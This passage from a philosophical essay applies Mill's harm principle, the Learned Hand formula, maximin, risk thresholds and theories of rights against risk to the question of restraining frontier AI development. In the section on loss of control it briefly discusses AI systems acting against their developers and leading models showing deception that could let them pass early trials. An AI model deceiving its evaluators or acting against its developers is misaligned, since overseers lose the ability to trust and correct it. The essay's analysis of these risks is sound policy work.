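Narayanan and Kapoor haven't withdrawn the argument. *At a glance*, a guide to their writing, still lists the 2024 essay among their foundational work, next to a lecture from July 2026. They repeated the essay's main points in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they cited licences for developing certain AI models as an example of a restriction on freedom.

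Their tone about precaution has softened somewhat. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they say that anticipated harm sometimes justifies restricting an activity, but that such restrictions need a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive measure would address the risk. They consider voluntary testing before release a relatively mild intervention and allow that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but they would still rather invest in society's ability to withstand attacks. Narayanan also told an interviewer, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about", though he expects AI's large effects to take decades.

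This looks like a change of emphasis rather than a reversal, though a strict reader of Mill would object that requiring a stronger justification for heavier restraint replaces a threshold with a sliding scale.

### Definite in kind, without a number

The 2025 essay also introduced the idea of a speculative risk, meaning one that might be zero and that further research could show to be zero or not. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative, because the asteroid either was on course to hit or wasn't, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense. An analyst who puts its probability over the next decade at 10% is mostly expressing the unpredictability of events, which further observation won't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an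 AI system causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, as speculative.

Their two examples show that a risk can be definite without a reliable number. The asteroid's 2% was well founded, but the 10% for nuclear war is largely a guess, since countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. Even so, nobody thinks the danger of nuclear war is imaginary. If governments could act only on well-founded probabilities, they would have to let a company sell nuclear warheads to private buyers, because nobody can say how likely a buyer is to use one. That risk is definite because everyone understands how a warhead kills people and why someone might set it off.

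Some critics of extinction forecasts argue along similar lines. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), named after the slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity, recommends examining the actual pathways to disaster. It dismisses most extinction scenarios but argues that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI. It also points out that extinction is the wrong standard. A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organization, ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because there aren't enough warheads, but such a war could still kill billions, and the harm principle applies to harms short of extinction.

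GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026) complains that the argument for extinction is vague. Its example is Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. When pressed for details, he mentioned a new virus, or a series of hacks that disabled critical infrastructure. The article calls such events crises, not the end of civilization, but says they justify regulation. Coxon's answer describes ways in which a great many people could die, though it may be a weak case for extinction.

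If "definite" means that someone can specify the mechanism, catastrophic misuse meets the standard fairly well. A group could use a model to help design a pathogen, then make and release it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the risk of bioweapons real, although they don't regard it as specifically an AI risk and would rather control the materials and equipment.

Loss of control is harder to specify. Anyone explaining the risk has to say why a system would act against its developers, why they wouldn't notice in time, and how it would get the means to do great damage. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute several of these steps. For example, they expect that a system that takes instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, which might let a system pass such early trials. But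 they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can address. A strict reader of Mill could therefore accept some restraints aimed at misuse and reject those aimed at loss of control, until tests or incidents supply the missing steps.

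## The view that probability, magnitude and value must be weighed

On the strict view, a risk is either definite enough to count or it isn't. In *Harm to Others*, the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg (1984) let the standard vary with how bad the harm would be and how valuable the risky conduct is.

The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before the state may prohibit the conduct that threatens it. Gravity and probability together make up the size of the risk, and the more valuable the conduct is, the more risk it is reasonable to accept. For example, an ambulance may drive through a town at a speed that would be unreasonable for a man who is late for lunch.

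Feinberg thought a legislature could do little with the harm principle without rules like these. In the synopsis that opens *Harm to Self* (1986), he writes that the bare principle is so vague that it may be impossible to tell how it applies to harms that are minor or only moderately probable. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, he says that one version of Mill's principle, which covers the "unreasonable risk of harm" to others as well as harm itself, is almost beyond controversy.

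These rules weigh the risk against the value of the conduct, but they don't address whether a prohibition would work. Feinberg's statement of the harm principle, quoted in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, does so through two conditions that both matter a great deal for AI. On his account, the state has a good reason for a criminal law if the law is likely to reduce harm to others, and if no alternative is likely to work as well without a greater sacrifice of other values.

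Someone who weighs risks this way has to judge conduct by what people could have known when they chose it. Simons, in *Negligence*, compares this to stopping a videotape at the moment of decision. A driver who speeds for no good reason is negligent even if he hits nobody. Likewise, a company that released a dangerous model without good reason would have acted wrongly even if nobody misused it.

### The Learned Hand formula

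American courts weigh risks in a similar way in negligence cases. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its loss. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand thought that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the loss if one happened (*L*). The owner should take the precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*.

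Suppose a watchman costs $50 a day, and without him the owner has a one in a thousand chance each day of losing a barge worth $100,000. The expected loss is $100 a day, so the owner should hire the watchman. If the watchman cost $150, the owner could reasonably do without him.

Courts use Hand's formula to decide whether the owner was at fault, and so whether he bears the loss. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, warns against confusing two questions that courts answer together in negligence cases: which risks the state should let people impose, and who should pay for the resulting harm. Only the first matters much in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or compensate.

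The formula has a bad reputation among some people because of the Ford Pinto, a small American car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. In the popular story, which Simons retells, Ford calculated that strengthening the tanks of 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost $137.5 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Ford valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, for a total of $49.5 million. Because this was less than the cost, it did not strengthen the tanks. White's *Risk-Utility Analysis and the Learned Hand Formula* opens with a court's condemnation of Ford for balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

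Simons calls the story mythical. The study covered rollover accidents in all cars sold in a typical year, a federal agency supplied the value of a life, and Ford didn't rely on the figures when it decided against strengthening the tank. Even taken at face value, the story is a poor argument against weighing risks. If Ford had valued a death at $700,000 and left the other figures alone, the repair would have been worth its cost. People may be shocked by the dollar value placed on a life rather than by the calculation itself.

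A better criticism is that the formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of loss. The tort scholar Keating argues that severe and irreparable injuries reasonably call for greater precautions than mild ones that money can fully repair, and that the common law of negligence doesn't make this clear enough. If he is right, multiplying probability by loss understates the case for precautions against an AI catastrophe, because extinction is irreparable.

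### A worked example

The same comparison works for a restraint on frontier AI. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without the restraint, *H* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the restraint removes, and *C* the cost of the restraint, including the benefits people forgo and the liberty they lose. The restraint is worthwhile when

*r* × *p* × *H* > *C*.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) points out that technical writers use "risk" both for the probability of an unwanted event and for its statistical expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% is giving the probability, but the decision depends on the expectation value.

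The table sets *H* at 8 billion, the number of people now alive. For *p*, it uses the median AI expert's 3% and the median superforecaster's 0.38%, both from the 2022 tournament, and one in a million for somebody who thinks the whole idea is far-fetched. It shows the expected number of lives a restraint would save if it removed half, a tenth or a fiftieth of the risk.

| Probability of extinction (*p*) | Expected deaths without restraint | Lives saved if *r* = 50% | Lives saved if *r* = 10% | Lives saved if *r* = 2% |
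|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 million | 120 million | 24 million | 4.8 million |
| 0.38% | 30.4 million | 15.2 million | 3.04 million | 608,000 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 160 |

The AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of about eight, but this changes the decision only if the loss from a restraint falls between the benefits the two estimates imply. A restraint that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile on both estimates if it causes a loss of less than about 3 million lives or their equivalent, and on neither if the loss is more than 24 million. The person who estimates one in a million would reject most restraints that both groups would accept.

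These figures leave out people who aren't born yet and disasters short of extinction. A fuller calculation would add up *p* × *H* for each kind of disaster. For example, a 5% chance of an engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people would add 5 million expected deaths, more than some of the extinction figures in the table.

### When the work moves elsewhere

Arguments about AI risk are mostly about *p*, but *r* matters just as much, because halving either one halves the benefit of the restraint.

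Suppose that one country's companies account for 40% of the risk, and that its government bans them from training new models. If the work stopped, *r* would be 40%, and the benefit at *p* = 3% would be 96 million lives. If 95% of the work instead moved abroad and was just as dangerous there, the ban would remove only a twentieth of that 40%, so *r* would be 2% and the benefit would be 4.8 million lives.

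A ban that achieves little could become harmful if the foreign developers are slightly less careful than the ones they replace. If they are 10% more dangerous, the risk created abroad is 41.8% of the original total, while the ban removed 40%. Then *r* is −1.8%, and at *p* = 3% the ban causes about 4.3 million expected deaths.

A pause has a similar weakness. If developers stop for two years and then carry on as they would have done, the catastrophe is just as likely but would come later. A pause reduces the risk only if somebody uses it to learn something or build better defences.

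These considerations leave room for some restraint, but they favour measures that developers can't escape by moving, such as an agreement between the main countries, or conditions on selling a model in a large market, which also bind foreign companies. They also mean that a government can't show that a ban is worthwhile just by showing that the activity is dangerous.

### The lives that AI might save

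The cost side can include lives too. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that a restraint delays medical uses of AI by one year, and that in that year they would have prevented 1% of these deaths. The delay then costs 600,000 lives. (The 1% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the true figure.)

A restraint that removes a tenth of the risk still passes easily at *p* = 3% and fairly comfortably at 0.38%. At one in a million it fails, because it saves 800 expected lives and loses 600,000. If the restraint removes only a fiftieth of the risk, the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 608,000 lives saved against 600,000 lost, so close that the decision would depend on the money and liberty at stake. If the delay lasted five years at the same yearly loss, the total loss would rise to 3 million lives, and even a restraint that removed a tenth of the risk would only just pass at 0.38%.

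The lives on the two sides may not count equally. Simons describes two speeding drivers. Amy is taking her child to hospital in what she reasonably believes is an emergency. Beatrice is hurrying to a business meeting, and reasonably believes that missing it would delay a health programme and might lead to several deaths. Many people think Amy is justified and Beatrice isn't, although Beatrice may save more lives. Simons concludes that we should balance several kinds of value instead of maximizing a total. A developer who defends a risky model because it will speed up drug discovery is more like Beatrice than Amy. This may explain why many people would give the future patients' lives less weight, though those lives still count.

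The inequality also justifies a restraint too easily, because it compares the restraint only with doing nothing. Suppose that a duty to test models removes 9% of the risk and imposes a burden equivalent to the loss of 50,000 lives, while a ban removes 10% and imposes a burden equivalent to 600,000. At *p* = 0.38%, the ban is better than nothing by a wide margin. But compared with the duty to test, it saves only another 304,000 lives and adds a burden equivalent to 550,000. At *p* = 3%, it saves another 2.4 million and is better than the duty to test. This is why Feinberg asks whether some other means would do as well without imposing a greater burden, although a legislature will usually face the harder choice between a weaker measure with a small burden and a stronger one with a large burden.

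Liberty is harder to include in the calculation. Feinberg's rules are partly meant to weigh the "interest in liberty" itself, but he doesn't say how much weight liberty has relative to lives, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Suppose a ban ends the careers of 10,000 engineers. However highly we value their freedom to do the work they love, it will look small next to 3 million deaths. So once *H* is the whole human population, liberty has little protection unless *p* or *r* is very low.

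### Tiny probabilities

If *H* is large enough, even a very low *p* may not protect anyone from restraint. Suppose an official says a mathematics paper has a one in a billion chance of leading, through some chain of later discoveries, to human extinction. Suppressing the paper would save eight expected lives, which seems more than enough to justify a fine for publishing it. If the official also counts everyone who might ever live and puts their number at ten thousand trillion, even a one in a trillion chance is worth 10,000 lives. This is a numerical version of Rothbard's complaint about vague threats, since an official who can imagine some path to catastrophe could restrain almost anything.

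Small probabilities aren't always suspect, though. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a plane from landing safely to one in a billion flight-hours, and this limit is credible because engineers can test the parts. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few. The official's claim is flawed because he has no evidence to distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, and the case for the fine depends on which it is.

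A common proposal is to set a probability floor and ignore any danger below it. Lawyers already disregard trivial harms, and Feinberg adopts the same rule. A floor would extend that rule to trivial probabilities. With a floor of one in a million, the official would have to leave the mathematician alone.

But a floor treats a series of small risks differently from one large risk of the same size. Suppose a company releases a thousand models, each with a 0.9 in a million chance of causing extinction. Each release falls below the floor, but together they carry a risk of about 0.09%, or 7.2 million expected deaths. Officials could apply the floor to the whole programme instead of each release, but then they need a rule for what belongs to one programme. Any group of harmless activities will also exceed the floor if it is large enough. The choice of one in a million rather than one in ten million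 is arbitrary too.

### Catastrophic risks on both sides

A restraint might itself cause a catastrophe. It could delay a system that would have stopped an engineered pandemic, or push development into secret military laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Governments might also abuse the powers a restraint gives them. If *q* is the probability that the restraint causes a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, the restraint reduces the total danger only if *r* × *p* is greater than *q*. For a restraint that removes a tenth of the risk, *q* has to be below 0.3% if *p* is the AI experts' median estimate, and below one in ten million if *p* is one in a million.

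This makes the method nearly useless when the probabilities are tiny. Anyone who can imagine a one in a million chance that AI destroys humanity can also imagine a one in a million chance that humanity dies for lack of AI, so the result depends on the difference between two invented numbers. At 3%, the danger from AI may clearly be the larger of the two, but that has to be argued.

### When nobody can give a probability

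The calculation so far assumes that *p* has some value. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can give a well-grounded one, and Narayanan and Kapoor say roughly this about extinction by AI. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of AI doom. Option uncertainty is, roughly, not knowing what the available choices would amount to, and state-space uncertainty is not knowing whether the list of possible situations is complete. Option uncertainty is as much a problem for *r* as for *p*, because nobody knows quite what an AI licensing scheme would lead to.

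One partial remedy is to start from the harm a restraint would do and calculate how high *p* must be to justify it. If a restraint leads to 600,000 deaths and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. An official then has to judge only whether *p* is above that figure, which may be easier than estimating *p* itself. In the 2022 tournament, at least three quarters of the AI experts and at least half of the superforecasters gave a higher figure. This doesn't answer somebody who thinks their forecasts are worthless, but it does mean the forecasts can be less precise and still be useful.

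The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who usually favours cost-benefit analysis, proposed another approach for dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI, and concludes that the worst case is bad enough to justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. (It treats the principle as a form of the precautionary principle.)

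Sunstein's principle is a limited version of maximin, the rule that we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If restraining AI would at worst leave the world poorer and sicker, and not restraining it would at worst kill everybody, maximin implies that we should restrain it, whatever *p* is.

Maximin is absurd as a rule for every decision. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who followed it would turn down a good job in another city and keep a bad one at home, because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls, who made the rule famous, thought it made sense only when the probabilities are very uncertain, the other options include outcomes we could hardly accept, and we care little about what we could gain above the guaranteed minimum. Decisions about AI may well meet the first two conditions, but it is much less clear that they meet the third, since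 a parent whose child has an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might add to medicine.

Maximin also makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse. The inequality at least gives a one in a trillion chance less weight than a one in a hundred chance, but maximin treats them the same. If restraint could also end in extinction, both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin cannot rank them.

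Anyone who uses the principle therefore needs to decide first which worst cases are realistic. They could require a specified mechanism and some evidence that it operates, which is the standard that best fits Mill's "definite risk". This would exclude the mathematics paper without requiring a number, and would probably include an AI-assisted pandemic. Even then, the principle wouldn't determine which restraint a government should choose. Sunstein himself says of climate change that "there are many methods by which to reduce the relevant risks", and the same is true of AI.

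### Published risk thresholds

Other dangerous industries often set a limit in advance to avoid arguing about each case. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes doing the same for AI. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

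We can put the three probabilities of extinction on this scale by spreading each evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The AI experts' 3% then gives everyone alive a yearly risk of death of about four in 10,000, well into the unacceptable range. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about five in 100,000, between the two limits. One in a million over the whole period gives about one in 78 million a year, far below the level that British regulators broadly accept. The comparison is rough, because the nuclear limits apply to a single plant and these figures cover all AI development. Most people would also want a stricter limit for a disaster that kills everyone at once.

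Koessler and colleagues think thresholds would make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the results, when it already wants to release the model. In 2024 they found that companies didn't appear to have clear limits of this kind. Companies that had set limits had mostly defined them by capability, such as a model's ability to help somebody carry out an attack.

The main weakness of risk thresholds is that they depend on estimates nobody can reliably produce. They also give companies a reason to understate the risk. Koessler and colleagues accept both points and recommend using thresholds indirectly. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then work out the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and estimate which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Finally, it would test for those capabilities and add safeguards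 if it found them. Koessler and colleagues still think the threshold should inform these decisions without determining them.

This is a sensible way to organize decisions, but it shifts the uncertainty to other judgments. A test can establish that a model gives good advice on growing a virus, but somebody still has to judge how much that advice raises the chance of a pandemic. Somebody also has to set the limit, which means deciding how much risk the benefits are worth. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set it. That seems right, since a company that sets its own limit is deciding how much danger other people should accept for the sake of its product.

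### Harm principle or cost-benefit analysis?

Even when probability, magnitude and value are weighed, the harm principle differs from plain cost-benefit analysis, which counts every gain and loss, because it limits what can count as a reason for restraint. The Victorian Web points out that if a frustrated desire is a harm, a fanatical Nazi is harmed when his desire to murder all Jews goes unfulfilled, though murdering them would harm them more. An analyst who counts every desire would count the Nazi's frustration as a loss and then outweigh it, but on Mill's view it has no weight at all.

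The two methods also treat distaste for AI differently. If 100 million people would each pay $10 to stop anyone from building a thinking machine, simply because the idea repels them, a cost-benefit analyst might count this as a billion dollars in favour of a ban, while a follower of Mill would not count it at all. But no such limit applies to what counts against restraint, which includes both the developer's profits and his pride in his work.

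Feinberg narrows the reasons for restraint further by counting only harms that set back a person's interests and also violate that person's rights, which excludes losses to which people have consented. *Harm Principles* explains that his theory presumes liberty, and that the state can rebut this presumption only with a reason of an approved kind. Preventing harm to others is one such reason, but it justifies coercion only if it is strong enough under the rules for weighing. Feinberg admits that with these additions the harm principle "loses all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

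Fried thinks the requirement of harm settles very few regulatory questions. It rules out regulating private conduct that other people merely dislike, but nearly everything a modern regulator deals with poses some risk to others, and the requirement can't distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. When her opponents say what a duty of care requires, their answers look to her like some version of cost-benefit analysis.

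She is close to right about an AI catastrophe. Nearly all of the expected deaths would be among people who never agreed to the risk, so Mill's limit on reasons removes almost nothing from the calculation. The limit matters more for smaller dangers, such as a chatbot that gives bad investment tips to adults who know its faults.

A follower of Mill can accept this, because Mill's two-stage test already ends with the question of whether interference does more good than harm. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a defence of compulsory vaccination, treats the two approaches as compatible. It argues from the harm principle rather than from total welfare, partly because its authors wanted the argument most likely to influence public health policy.

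But a follower of Mill who accepts the weighing has to accept its result whether it favors restraint or release. If a model's expected benefits are large enough, the weighing makes it reasonable to expose billions of people to a small chance of death, even if nobody asked them.

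## The view that imposing risk without consent wrongs people

Some philosophers think it matters a great deal whether people have consented to the risks others impose on them. They think anyone who exposes others to a serious risk owes them a justification, and that doing so without one wrongs them even if nothing bad happens.

The view is most attractive in a case from *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022). Target shares a house with Shooter, who enters her bedroom without waking her and plays a round of Russian roulette, with the gun aimed at her. No bullet comes out, and Shooter never plays again. Nearly everyone thinks Shooter did something badly wrong, but it is hard to say what Target has lost.

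The release of an AI model could be a case of the same kind. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares OpenAI's plan to release its model GPT-5 with a taxi driver's plan to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering. GPT-5 came out that year, and no catastrophe followed. If the release carried a real chance of catastrophe, did it wrong anybody?

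### Is risk itself a harm?

The simplest explanation of Shooter's wrong would be that the risk harmed Target. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein defended this idea in 2003, distinguishing "risk-harm", which people suffer just by being at risk, from "outcome-harm", the injury that may or may not follow. She argued that people prefer not to be at risk, and that frustrating this preference makes their lives go worse. If a pilot neglects to repair his engine, his passengers belong to a group that dies more often than people in sound planes, and they would rather not belong to it. On Finkelstein's account, the pilot has harmed them even if he lands safely.

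One difficulty for the desire-based account is that a newborn baby on the plane has no preferences about engines, and a thrill-seeker may enjoy the danger, yet the pilot seems to treat both badly. Another is that the size of the risk depends on which group we put a passenger in. She might have a 50% chance of dying as someone in a defective plane, but only a 5% chance as someone who flies on a Thursday. If she objects only to the 50% risk, the pilot has harmed her under one description but not the other. That is odd, because a stabbing hurts its victim however we describe it. This difficulty is worse with AI, because nobody has found a useful group of similar cases. Zhou defends the desire-based account against its critics in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular.

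Bowen thinks risk is never harmful, or harmful only in a small range of cases. He uses a standard account of harm, on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off, all things considered, than she would have been without it. Target wakes up exactly as she would have anyway. If Shooter tells her about the game, she may lose sleep, buy a lock or move out, but those harms result from finding out, which she might never do.

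*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) describes how the legal philosopher Stephen Perry reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose a toxin at work gives a severe lung disease to 25% of the men who breathe it, and only men with traits that allow the toxin to act will fall ill. The 25% figure reflects our ignorance of which men have those traits, and makes no difference to any one man's situation. Some AI risk may be like this. If it is already settled whether a finished model will turn against its developers, then "a 10% risk" describes our ignorance of the model.

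John Oberdiek thinks that risk harms people by reducing their autonomy. If a bullet whizzes past your head, you have lost the option of stepping safely to the left, even if you never knew about the bullet. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, objects that the victim of an attempted murder would hardly complain of losing that option. Oberdiek's view also doesn't explain what is wrong with shooting at someone in a coma, who couldn't have moved anyway.

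Placani thinks that the gunman damages his victim's dignity by treating her as a target. Placani confines the argument to people who create a risk because they want the harm. It would cover a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a pathogen, but not the model's developer, who doesn't want anyone to die. Placani says that reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but doesn't try to determine which ones do.

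Bowen seems to be right about AI. People who slept through the release of GPT-5 are no worse off for whatever risk it carried.

### Harm, risk and Mill's principle

If risk is a harm, Mill's principle applies to a dangerous training run as soon as the run begins. But it also applies to driving and to going to work with a cough. The first stage of the two-stage test would exclude almost nothing, so the case for restraint would nearly always depend on whether interference does more good than harm.

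Mill's principle can cover Shooter even if risk isn't a harm, because Mill writes of using power in order to prevent harm. Someone who snatches the gun before Shooter pulls the trigger is trying to prevent harm, whether or not the chamber is loaded. Bowen instead takes Mill to hold that society may restrict conduct only if it would have been harmful to others, and Shooter's conduct wasn't. But Mill also mentions "probability of damage" alongside damage, so society can restrain dangerous conduct without first deciding whether risk is a harm.

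The dispute matters more once the risk has passed. Adler argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that if torts and crimes require harm, imposing a risk, in the statistical sense regulators often use, should be neither. A developer that ran a 1% risk of catastrophe but caused no harm would then have committed no tort or crime.

A follower of Mill could reply that punishing people who endanger others, even when no harm results, deters others from doing the same. In an example from Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Punishing Beth may protect other pedestrians even if she did Adam no harm. But this doesn't account for the complaint that Adam himself seems to have, which would remain even if punishing Beth deterred nobody.

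### A right against risk

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) explains that complaint by arguing that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them. On this view, Beth infringed Adam's right and Shooter infringed Target's, even if no harm resulted.

An absolute right not to be put at risk without consent would prohibit too much. Nobody could drive to work, because every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk without asking them.

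Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows how hard it is to apply an absolute rule to risk. Suppose the rule is that no benefit, however large, can justify killing an innocent person. If it covers any chance of death above zero, it forbids nearly everything, and if it covers only certain death, it forbids nearly nothing. A threshold in between, such as 1%, leads to a paradox. If two models each had a 0.9% chance of killing someone, and the benefits were large enough, a company could release either one, whether or not it released the other. But the rule would forbid releasing both, because together they carry a chance of about 1.8%.

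Häggström raises a related problem for what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson's is 2%. If he allowed each new model a separate 2% chance of causing extinction, it would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

McCarthy doesn't give the right against risk infinite weight, so Huemer's argument against rights of infinite weight doesn't apply to it. Suppose a man suddenly needs a little of his neighbour's medicine to stay alive, and the neighbour is away. He may take it, though he infringes her property right and owes her compensation. He may not take it merely for pleasure, or if she needs it to survive. McCarthy concludes that the more an infringement burdens the person whose right it is, the more good it must do to be permissible.

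He measures the burden of a risk by its expectation value, the harm multiplied by its probability. A small benefit is therefore enough to justify ordinary driving, but perhaps no benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation, except in self-defence and similar cases.

Unlike the previous view, McCarthy's compares the benefits with the burden on each person who has the right. He thinks the benefits probably have to be much greater than that burden, and that perhaps at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. An AI system that mildly amused five billion people might fail this last condition if it exposed everyone to a 0.38% chance of death. A system that found a cure for a fatal cancer would meet it, because a patient whose life it saved would gain more than anyone loses by bearing that risk. So this right rules out imposing serious risks for trivial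 purposes, but it doesn't clearly rule out frontier AI.

Steigleder includes the need for justification in the right itself, which is everyone's right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons". He holds that everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He separates risks that we must generally permit, because forbidding them would take away too much freedom, from risks that we can't generally permit, because they threaten people's well-being too much. Driving presumably belongs with the permitted risks, but training a frontier model seems not to. Hardly anyone needs to train one to lead an ordinary life, so a rule against doing it without good reasons would restrict most people's freedom very little.

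### Reciprocity, shared benefits and compensation

*Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (Hurd, 2003) examines a different explanation of why driving is acceptable, given by the American legal scholar George Fletcher. In Fletcher's view, two drivers on the same road expose each other to roughly the same risk, so neither has much to complain about. But a pilot who flies over a house exposes its owner to a risk that the owner doesn't return, so the pilot should pay if he crashes into the house.

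Like the pilot, an AI developer imposes risk on people who impose none in return. Two rival developers may endanger each other equally, but a schoolteacher in Peru endangers neither of them. Reciprocity can't fully explain which risks are permissible, though, because we let people drive past a toddler who poses no danger to them.

Sven Ove Hansson's proposal handles the toddler case better. He thinks, roughly, that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. The toddler benefits from ambulances and food deliveries. Developers could say something similar about AI, since many of them expect it to benefit everybody. But they would have to show that the people exposed to the risk, not only their customers and shareholders, can expect to gain more than they stand to lose. A villager without electricity may gain very little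 from frontier AI for years, but an engineered pandemic could kill him.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gives two reasons why a libertarian shouldn't let people violate rights whenever they pay for the damage. First, people would live in fear of having their arms broken, even if they were sure of being paid. Second, a payment that only covers the victim's loss leaves the whole gain with the violator, whereas the victim could have bargained for a share of it. The second reason applies directly to AI, because a company that paid people just enough to offset the risk would keep all the profit from endangering them.

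Nozick admitted that risk was a serious problem for natural rights theories like his own. His solution allows people to prohibit some dangerous activities, but requires them to compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his main use of this principle. A dominant protection agency may stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights by force, since they might start open conflict, but it must compensate them.

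AI companies' claim to public compensation for a ban looks weak under Nozick's principle. His example of someone owed compensation is an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive. He limits the principle to activities that are common and important in people's lives, and doesn't mean it to cover people who play Russian roulette on others. Training frontier models is important to a few companies, but it isn't common. An engineer who could no longer work in her profession might have a better claim.

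### Paying people before a catastrophe

No one could be compensated after extinction, so some people who want to halt AI development have argued, from strictly libertarian premises, that developers should buy what they call apocalypse insurance.

The argument starts with a factory that fills a neighbour's house with lead dust. Most libertarians would make the owner pay for the damage. If he might do more damage than he can pay for, he should have to insure himself. Going uninsured would be a kind of theft, because he would keep the gains while other people bore the losses he couldn't pay for.

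No AI developer could pay for everybody's lives. Ordinary insurance doesn't help, because an insurer would sell cover against extinction for almost nothing, knowing that it would never have to pay a claim. So the developer must pay people in advance for permission to put their lives at risk, and stop if it can't afford their price.

The scheme parallels another suggestion of McCarthy's, that our compensation practices reflect a basic norm that people are liable for imposing risk. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend this idea against the charge that it conflicts with central features of negligence law.

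The argument shows that a libertarian can object to AI development without making an exception for it. Nobody expects governments to adopt the scheme soon, but its difficulties affect any attempt to base restraint on consent.

One difficulty is who sets the probability. Suppose that everyone would accept $1 for a one in a million chance of death, and that the price rises in proportion to the risk. (Real people would probably want disproportionately more for larger risks.)

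| Probability of extinction | Payment to each person | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $1 | $8 billion |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022) | $3,800 | about $30 trillion |
| 3% (median AI expert, 2022) | $30,000 | $240 trillion |

A leading AI company might be able to raise $8 billion, but nobody could raise $240 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. Whoever sets the probability therefore decides whether the scheme acts as a fee or a ban.

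Developers can hardly set the risk estimate themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. If Anthropic's bill depended on such remarks, he would have a strong reason to stop making them. Supporters of the scheme suggest prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the odds serve as the estimate. But nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the odds would be hard to trust.

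A developer might also try to pay with wealth it doesn't yet have. If it had planned to keep 10% of the wealth from a future superintelligent system and give away the rest, it could offer to keep only 9% and call the difference its payment. Everyone would be in as much danger as before, and the promise would be worthless if the catastrophe happened. But if the scheme excludes such promises, it could prevent a project that has a small chance of disaster and a very large chance of making nearly everyone's life much better.

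### People who refuse any price

Some people would accept a substantial risk of death for a million dollars, and others wouldn't accept it for any sum. If everyone has to consent, one refusal is enough to stop the project, and young children can't consent at all.

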